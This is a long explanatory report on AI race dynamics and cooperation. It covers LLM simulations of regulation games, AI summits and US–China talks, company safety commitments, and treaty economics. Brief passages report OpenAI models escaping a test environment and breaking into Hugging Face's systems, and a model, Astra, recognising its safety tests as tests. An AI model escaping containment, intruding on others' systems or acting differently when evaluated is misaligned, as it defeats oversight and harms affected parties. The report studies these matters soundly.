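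When a user trusts AI enough to adopt it, the developer and the regulator each gain 4. Complying with safety rules lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and being caught not complying lowers it by 1.5. When users trust AI unconditionally, the developer therefore earns 3.5 by complying, and by not complying earns 4 under a lax regulator or 2.5 under a strict one. Enforcement lowers the regulator's payoff by either 0.5 or 5, and the government may give it a bonus for catching an unsafe developer.

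If users cannot see the regulator's record, the evolutionary theory usually predicts trusting users, unsafe developers and lax regulators. When GPT-4o played these roles, its users were mostly less trusting and its regulators more diligent, especially when the bonus was high. Mistral Large often chose trust, safe development and enforcement, even when enforcement took 5 off the regulator's payoff. With trusting users and safe developers, a regulator that enforces the rules then loses 1, when it could have gained 4 by doing nothing, so Mistral Large's regulator was not simply maximising its payoff.

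The results differ most when users can see the regulator's record and trust AI only if that record is good. These were the usual outcomes in a single round:

| Cost of enforcement | Evolutionary theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Trust and safe development | Trust and safe development | No trust, unsafe development |
| 5 | No trust, unsafe development | Mostly trust and safe development | No trust, unsafe development |

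GPT-4o and Mistral Large each match the theory in one row, but neither reproduces the predicted breakdown when enforcement becomes expensive. An adviser would recommend publishing regulators' records after testing the policy only on GPT-4o, but would warn against it after testing only on Mistral Large.

Repeating the game for ten rounds did not reliably increase cooperation, although in game theory repetition often helps because players can respond to what others did before. When GPT-4o played the roles, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while users remained distrustful. With Mistral Large, trust and compliance fell at first and then recovered. Adding a short personality description to one player's instructions, such as that of a cautious user or a strict regulator, made distrust and unsafe development the usual outcome for both models, in a setting where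 GPT-4o had mostly chosen trust before.

The paper suggests that GPT-4o may have played users as suspicious because of public attitudes in its training text. The game is unusual enough that the models probably hadn't memorised the answer, though they might have done so for the prisoner's dilemma. They could still be repeating what people write about regulators and technology companies. If so, the simulation would measure public opinion, indirectly and rather unreliably, instead of testing how a policy works.

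### Newer models in a race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven newer language models with 340 people in the two-player race described earlier, where playing unsafely earns more in every round but adds risk. The race ends at an unpredictable point, and the player in front wins a prize of 100. The winner then loses everything with a probability equal to the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) times the share of rounds they played unsafely.

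The evolutionary theory predicts unsafe play 99% of the time when the maximum risk is at its lowest level, 98% at the middle level and 2% at the highest. People did not follow this pattern, and they showed no clear difference in behaviour between the two higher levels. The newer models varied widely. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The human average was 56%.

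GPT-5.4-nano looks like a good stand-in for people on that measure because its average was similar, but it made its choices differently. The other player's last move was by far the best predictor of what a person would do next, while no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. A simulated player that responds little to its rival's moves could make transparency rules look useless in tests.

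People also differed much more from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two of them, both of which began with safe play on each side. Running one model many times is therefore more like asking the same person repeatedly than like surveying many people.

The paper also tests whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, understands the game. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Leading models would presumably do much better on such arithmetic, but wording would still influence a model that understood the rules. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind,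 as people tend to. Told that its company's boss was a keen risk-taker, it took more risks when it was ahead.

A language model can also play against people. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which an off-the-shelf AI system played a hostile state against NATO defence attachés in an imagined Arctic crisis. The organisers, at George Mason University in the United States, wanted to know whether it could credibly pursue one national strategy over time. Such a system could fill the empty Chinese seat in RAND's exercises. But experienced officials can judge only whether its moves are plausible, because they don't know what the real government would do. The differences between models also suggest that the result could depend on which system is used.

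### Why a handful of runs cannot give odds

If each of the four groups in the Robot Insurgency exercise were equally likely to make either of two choices, all four would make the same one by chance one time in eight. Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising would be enough to show a strong pattern within the game, but that pattern would still depend on the designers' rules and on who came to play. RAND invited officials partly because they had worked on AI or shown an interest in it, and those who agreed to spend a day on the exercise probably take the danger of rogue AI more seriously than the average minister.

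Running more games would not correct errors in the facilitators' rules. If the rules make a catastrophe twice as likely as it really is, a thousand games will produce a very precise estimate of the wrong probability. Similarly, the easy victory in the exercise modelled on Plan A is not evidence that the United States will have an unusually worried and capable government, because the exercise assumed one from the start.

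A single run can still show that something is possible. After the Robot Insurgency exercise, an official who might have assumed that the government could switch off dangerous machines in an emergency would know to ask who has the authority, which companies to call and whether the machines have an off switch. Someone can look up the answers, and the questions are worth asking whether the chance of such an attack is 1% or 30%.

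## How much have governments and companies cooperated on AI so far?

Governments have signed many agreements on AI since 2023 and have had little trouble keeping them, mostly because the agreements require little. Observers disagree about whether such limited agreements are worthless or a sensible start. In tabletop exercises, by contrast, players often reach international agreements and then struggle to keep them.

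### Four summits

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in England. The signatories recognised that the most capable models might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study the risks together but did not promise to limit anything.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. China attended but did not sign. The governments hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China, while the United States and Britain refused.

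The United States and China both signed the New Delhi text in February 2026, along with more than 80 other governments. MeriTalk contrasts the Bletchley text's focus on safety with New Delhi's emphasis on voluntary, industry-led measures, which suits the Trump administration. The first and last of the four texts are the only ones both countries have signed, and neither contains an obligation they could break. By a count of signatures, cooperation rose between 2025 and 2026, even though the governments in New Delhi set themselves a less demanding task than those in Seoul.

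### Testing, reporting and treaty law

Much of the practical cooperation happens between summits. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government teams that test advanced models, in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the EU launched a network of such bodies. Its members, which do not include China, have tested the same models side by side to see why their results differed. The British and American institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The institutes depend on developers for access, though, and cannot block a release.

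The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its testers still support cooperation, but under the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 they also look for security flaws and hidden backdoors in rival countries' AI, according to MeriTalk's *White House Proposes NATO-Style AI Alliance*.

The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima process. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the code, and about 20 organisations did so in the first round. The OECD, which runs the questionnaire, does not check the answers.

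The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the only legally binding agreement on AI. The United States signed it under President Biden, but it binds only countries that ratify it. It does little to restrain a race between companies or armies, because it does not cover national defence, allows members to exempt national security, and lets each member decide whether to apply its rules directly to private companies.

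In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel may assess evidence but not prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. China supports the UN's role and has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai. China presents it largely as a way to give developing countries access to AI, so joining would not require a government to slow its AI developers.

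### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI risk under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Contacts between the US and Chinese governments increased sharply in autumn 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) describe the deal in nearly the same terms, so both sides probably understood it the same way. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, a computer intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff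 the channel on each side. In mid-November, the public still hadn't been told who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel could help when a government does not know whether a rival or a rogue AI has attacked it, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also quoted in The Straits Times, raises the same worry about real AI agents that break into sensitive American or Chinese systems. But a phone call helps only if the other side believes the caller, and a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. The caller would need evidence to share, such as records of what the AI agents had done.

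The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua reported that Xi spoke more generally about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both versions. Bessent's interview is weak evidence of a military commitment until the governments publish a shared text.

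None of this has slowed the competition. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In September, Trump had told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that this confidence gives Trump more room to approve talks, but that an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

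### Other governments try for more

Several other initiatives came within weeks of the Shenzhen meeting. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

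On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, the compact would have a wider reach than the Paris Call, but either country could try to weaken it.

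Guterres's timetable looks ambitious compared with the talks on autonomous weapons. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resists binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

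### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories include firms from the United States, China, Europe, South Korea and the Gulf. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before the Paris summit, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below those thresholds. As written, this last promise is the most demanding in any of the agreements since 2023.

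Checking whether companies have published safety policies is easier than judging the policies' quality. By the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, or 60% of the signatories. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that the leading companies' policies contain firm promises to halt or withhold a model and name who decides, but don't explain how companies would respond together to a crisis. For example, no policy has a clear trigger for a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself further.

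In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing safety results at the same time. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several outside experts believe the incident may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policy, at which the company has pledged to pause development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not confirmed this but did deactivate the research model involved.

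In a second case, described by Rodriguez (2026), OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It later released Astra even though testers had told the company they could not determine whether the model was safe, partly because Astra recognised about half the tests as tests. The pause suggests that company policies have some effect even without a regulator. The release shows how much the burden of proof matters, because weak tests favour release if a company may go ahead until someone demonstrates danger, but favour waiting if it has to demonstrate safety first.

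Some of the promises are also conditional. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, and Mengesha describes a comparable provision at Anthropic. Such conditions can work between two developers, as in Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments. But with twenty signatories and other companies that haven't signed, one careless company could free all the others from their commitments.

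Earlier promises to the White House offer a rough comparison. Seven companies made voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more followed in September (White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)), and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 on how far their public disclosures showed that they had kept these commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights (the files a thief would need to copy a model), the average was only 17%. Companies may do more than they disclose, especially about security, so the scores may understate their compliance.

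### The pacing statement and the answer from Washington

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after OpenAI's disclosure in July, employees of competing companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

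The statement had 1,224 signatures when Zvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An early count found 546 from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google and its laboratory DeepMind (about 2%). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

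The statement's vague wording allowed people with quite different aims to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed as viemccoy opposed stopping. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the statement played down the chance that AI destroys civilisation. Zvi thought the vagueness was acceptable in exchange for so many senior signatures. That seems right for a request to build tools, but the disagreements will return as soon as someone has to decide when to use those tools.

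OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had talked to the White House about the need for pacing. He wanted government, rather than any one company, to have the tools and make the decisions, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In September, Amodei went further by calling on the leading firms to slow down. Elon Musk and Altman also said safety measures needed time to catch up.

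Trump refused, saying on 29 September that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and praising the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to The Journal's *Trump and tech bosses agree to 'self-police' AI*. That day, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

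On 3 December, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board review by that January date (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

The signatories of the July statement asked for an international way to slow AI development, but the accord established domestic audits that do not limit its pace. The audits could still be useful later, since an auditor who knows what a company is training could also check whether it had stopped. But the accord does not require auditors to report to rivals or foreign governments.

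The US government delayed some models in 2026, but it acted alone. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI postponed the full release of another after officials examined its capabilities. An order of 2 June also invites developers to voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners (R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026)). Much of the wider policy is confidential, as Nolan's title indicates, so rivals cannot read it and it gives them no reason to slow down in return.

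### Cheap promises or groundwork?

The table lists the main agreements reached by early December 2026.

| Agreement | US and China | Binding? | Cost to members | Verification | Known compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Both | No | Almost none | None | Too vague to judge |
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | US only | No | Paperwork | None; companies report on themselves | About 20 reports in the first round |
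| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Companies from both | No | High if a company has to stop | None required | 12 of 20 published policies by end of 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | US signed; China did not | Once ratified | Legal duties, with wide exemptions | Members report | Little evidence yet |
| Network of institutes, 2024 | US only | No | Staff and testing budgets | Members compare test results | Several joint tests |
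| Paris statement, 2025 | China only | No | Almost none | None | Too vague to judge |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025 | China in favour; US voted against the panel's members | No | Small budgets | None | Panel appointed |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Both | No | Almost none | None | Too vague to judge |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Both | No treaty | Admitting accidents | None announced | No publicly known use |
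| White House Accord, September 2026 | US companies | No | Audits and board reviews | Outside auditors | First deadline is 31 December |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Neither government; some US companies | No | Tests and alerts | Outside tests "where appropriate" | Too early |

Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, is pessimistic about cooperation. In its view, the United States has no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods, and smaller countries want access to AI more than they want rules. Chatham House also compares the £100 million Britain gave its safety institute for its first two years with the $527 billion the largest cloud companies were due to invest in 2026 alone, which is roughly £100 million every two hours.

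These are strong reasons to expect little cooperation, but some are weaker than they look. Inspectors who count chips, as in the deal imagined in *AI 2040*, would not need to see model weights. Chatham House also describes global talks as at a standstill, which no longer fits relations between Washington and Beijing. It allows that a crisis might produce more cooperation. The White House Accord and the US–China channel both came within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. If the disclosure prompted them, a fairly harmless incident was enough to produce meetings and audits, but it did not produce limits.

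Governments accept substantial economic costs when cooperation is aimed at a rival, but they have been unwilling to do so for restraints that also bind themselves. The AI Action Plan proposes an alliance whose members would adopt matching export controls, which would reduce their own companies' sales. Chatham House describes a related American coalition, Pax Silica, as a partnership for secure supply chains and economic advantage.

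The more hopeful reading is that a stricter agreement would need testing and incident reports anyway. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose work on transparency, verification technology and diplomacy that would be worthwhile even if nobody ever slowed AI down. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file in advance what they would do in specified emergencies, so that they don't first discuss it during one.

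*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without these, a government may not learn of an accident in time to warn Beijing or Washington. In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Had the victim been a Chinese power company, the new channel would not have helped during those days, and an American official might even have used it to deny American involvement in good faith.

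The pessimistic reading better describes the past three years. The hopeful reading is mainly about what comes next, and it would be more convincing if easy steps had regularly led to more demanding ones. This has sometimes happened. Government testing began with a few volunteers in 2023, and six large companies have now agreed to outside audits. But the shared thresholds from Seoul disappeared within a year, and a change of president led the United States to refuse a declaration after signing earlier ones.

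### What the models assume about cooperation

In most of the race models, cooperating means holding back, pausing or moving at a safe speed. No government has agreed to do any of these. Because AI agreements so far have hardly tested anyone's willingness to give something up, their success rate would be little help in predicting whether a deal to limit the pace of AI development would last.

The pacing statement also doesn't show whether the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios says, or a stag hunt, because their reluctance to slow down alone would fit either. Experts told Nolan that the developers want someone to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. The wish for common rules hints at a prisoner's dilemma, since verification alone might be enough in a stag hunt. But companies unsure which game they were in would also want common rules.

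AI developers also know less about each other's progress than the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where each firm learns of its rival's progress immediately or after a fixed delay. The US–China channel covers accidents but not the speed of development. Through early access under the June order, the American government learns about a model shortly before release, but competitors and China do not. No arrangement yet gives one developer regular, verified information about what another is training.

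The United States was also divided in 2026. The heads of several leading American companies wanted at least the option of slowing down, but the US president rejected it. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors (Baker Botts). A model with one set of payoffs for "the United States" cannot represent this dispute, which may affect whether the country makes China any offer.

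Events in 2026 look more like the AI Futures Project exercise with a confident American government than like Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the laggard is reluctant. Trump gave the American lead as his reason for not opening up to China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." China has not publicly offered a pause either, so nobody knows whether it would accept one. Trump's remark suggests that a narrower lead, or a more frightening accident, might change American policy more than another declaration would.

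## What do treaties and experiments outside AI show about when cooperation lasts?

Governments have signed treaties on trade, pollution, human rights and weapons for decades, and researchers have tried to measure what many of those treaties achieved. This record helps show which treaty designs have lasted when promises were hard to keep, but it is a poor guide to how any particular AI treaty would turn out.

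### How often treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined 224 statistical studies from six fields. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

The team also compared four design features of the treaties in those five fields: transparency, oversight, complaint procedures, and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results, but the evidence is thin. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms and none of the 28 treaties in the other four fields did, so the finding is based on only two treaties. Enforcement also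 can't fully explain the success of trade and finance treaties, because only nine of those 20 had it.

Governments also choose which treaties to join. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour, and suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards. Conditions in such countries might have worsened even without the treaty. Similarly, enforcement could look more effective than it is if governments accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

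The poor average results of human rights treaties are weak evidence about whether inspecting data centres would work. A government that tortures prisoners loses nothing when another government does the same, so showing it that others comply gives it no new reason to stop. In a stag hunt, where each government prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to, that information could be decisive.

Studies found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman takes this as a sign that treaties work through social pressure during the negotiations. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course.

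A later review of research on a single agreement shows how hard these effects are to measure. In 2004, the economist Andrew Rose found little sign that joining the WTO or its predecessor, the GATT, increased a country's trade. In *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025) collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, most of them written in response to Rose. On average, membership raises trade between two members by 23% and between a member and a non-member by 14%. Campos and colleagues found no evidence that journals had favoured positive results, and their own calculations put the increase between members higher, at 38% to 54%. The 2022 synthesis had only about four studies per treaty, so its findings of "no measurable effect" may often reflect a lack of research.

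The gap between 23% and 14% may also help explain why trade agreements last, because outsiders get some of the benefit but members get more.

### Why many members and large gains rarely go together

A country that stays out of a climate treaty gets the same climate as the members and pays none of the costs. Economists call this free riding. No world government can force the country to join or stop it from leaving, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

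Barrett, in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO (the UN's food and agriculture agency), applies this to ten identical countries that share a polluted environment. Each country's net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where q is its own cut in pollution and Q is the total cut by all ten. In the example, w is 10 and c is 0.25. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because beyond that its costs rise faster than its benefits. Treaty members also count one another's benefits, so with k members each cuts 40 × k units.

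| Members | Cut by each member | Each member's benefit | Each outsider's benefit | What a member gains by leaving | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | – | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | −200 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 0 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 9,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 12,600 | 200,000 |

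The treaty stops growing at three members. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining but gets 6,200 by staying out. Three members achieve only about 12% of the possible improvement over having no treaty. As the treaty grows, each member has to cut more, so a country saves more by leaving, while the remaining members respond to one departure by cutting only slightly less.

Repeating the game doesn't solve the problem, even if all ten countries cooperate and threaten to stop for good if anyone cheats. The threat isn't credible, because everyone can foresee that after somebody has cheated, all ten would do better to forgive and start again. If countries believed the threat, it would deter any country that values the next period at least half as much as the present one. A cheat would get 36,200 instead of 20,000 for one period and 3,800 in every period after that, so it would gain 16,200 once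 and then lose 16,200 each period.

When countries make only threats they would carry out, fewer of them can sustain full cooperation as the potential gain grows. In a version of the model about paying for conservation in poorer countries, also in the FAO report, three countries can sustain full cooperation when the potential gain is 182 (in arbitrary units), seven when it is 12.4, and 23 when it is 0.2. A long list of signatories is therefore a reason to suspect that a treaty requires little. The New Delhi text on AI fits this pattern, with more than 80 signatories and no obligation that any of them could break.

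Other economists have found ways around the limit of three. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, describes a model in which members agree on emissions but decide for themselves how much to invest in clean technology. Countries invest too little just before new talks, because a country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply and will have to accept a stricter limit. A long agreement postpones this problem. But if one country stays out, the others may sign a short agreement so that it can join the next one. Investment then falls, which also hurts the country that stayed out. Expecting this, countries are more willing to join at the start, so much larger coalitions can be stable.

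Researchers also disagree about whether broad treaties have to be shallow. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy, and that it disappears for many problems if members may set different ones. In *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones, and membership can grow over time. This favours starting with modest commitments on climate, where a decade of small cuts still helps. The approach is less clearly suited to a technology that might become dangerous before even one short agreement ends.

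Cooperation on advanced AI is easier than cooperation on climate in one respect, since two countries lead in AI and a two-country treaty is always stable in Barrett's example. It may be harder in another respect, because a country outside an AI agreement might speed up when it sees a chance to overtake, whereas Barrett's outsiders keep cutting 40 units whatever the members do.

### Making it expensive to stay out

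The last row of the table implies that a penalty of more than 12,600 for staying out would keep all ten countries in the treaty. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calculates what tariffs could achieve as such a penalty. Members of his club agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

In one example, the other rich countries have joined, the minimum price is $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding what to do. The figures are its annual gains in billions of dollars:

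| | No tariff | 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| United States joins | −1.2 | 35.5 |
| United States stays out | 7.0 | −8.6 |
| Gain from joining | −8.2 | 44.1 |

Without tariffs, the United States would lose by joining because it would pay for its own cuts while most of the benefit went abroad. With tariffs, it avoids $15.6 billion in losses from other countries' tariffs and gains $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. That gain would disappear once every country had joined, and avoiding tariffs would then be the only reason to stay. Nordhaus estimates that even at a 2% tariff, leaving a club of all the other regions would cost the United States $10 billion a year, slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save on climate policy.

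He then tests 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff on 15 regions of the world. Without a tariff, no region joins the club at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff secures all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff secures nearly all of them. A target of $100 mostly fails. Cutting emissions that far is so expensive that most regions prefer to pay the tariffs, and because few regions join, those outside the club face few tariffs. At medium tariff rates, a $100 target leads to a lower average global carbon price than a $50 target.

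These results depend on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but outsiders would have to accept that change too. If they responded with their own tariffs, enforcing the rules would also hurt the members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that tying trade to another goal creates at best a coordination game, and countries cannot count on reaching the good equilibrium. In their laboratory experiments, tying the two together sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending on how much players could gain from trade itself.

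A less demanding club might be easier to start. Iverson (2024) models a club in which the United States and the European Union set a high carbon price, and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. This gives the two leaders an extra reason to raise their price, because doing so also raises everyone else's. The scheme cuts emissions four and a half times as much as countries would without coordination, but still only a third as much as would be ideal.

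For AI, restricting access to advanced chips could serve the same purpose as the tariff. The threat would be strong against countries that can't make their own, and much weaker against the United States or China. The restrictions would also have to end when a country joined the agreement. If export controls apply to a country because it is a rival, regardless of how it behaves, they give it no reason to accept limits.

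### What happens when nobody knows where the danger starts

In Barrett's and Nordhaus's models, countries suffer a little more with each unit of pollution, but a catastrophe may happen all at once when total pollution crosses a threshold. In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested how people handle this kind of risk. They gave each member of a six-person group €40 and let each player pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost all of it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

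A player who paid a fair share kept €20 if the group succeeded. One who paid nothing while the group failed could expect €4 at the 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. It was therefore reasonable to let the group fail at the lowest risk, and none of the ten groups facing it reached the target. At the middle risk, only one in ten reached it. At the 90% risk, players could expect five times as much from paying a fair share and succeeding as from paying nothing and failing, yet half of the groups failed. These players knew the target, the deadline and the risk, and could see what everyone had paid.

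In a 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg added uncertainty about the threshold. Groups of ten could discuss their plans before contributing. When groups knew exactly how much they needed to contribute, nearly all avoided the catastrophe. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. But when groups knew only that the threshold lay within a wide range, cooperation collapsed.

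An invented example shows why. Ten countries can each supply units of restraint at a cost of 1 per unit, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 30. Suppose they all know that preventing it takes 150 units. If the other nine supply 135, the tenth will pay 15 to avoid losing 30. Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Each extra unit in that range then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 3 to the ten countries together but only 0.3 to the one supplying the unit, which is less than the cost of 1. So each country leaves the restraint to the others, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. All ten suffer the catastrophe, even though supplying 200 units would have prevented it for only 20 each.

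Better knowledge can reverse this, but only if it narrows the range enough. If research narrows the range to 130–170, a unit lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points and is worth 0.75 to the country that supplies it, which is still less than it costs. At 140–160, the unit is worth 1.5, and cooperation becomes possible again. Another experiment by the same two economists, published in 2014, had a similar result: groups often succeeded when the range was narrow but not when it was wide.

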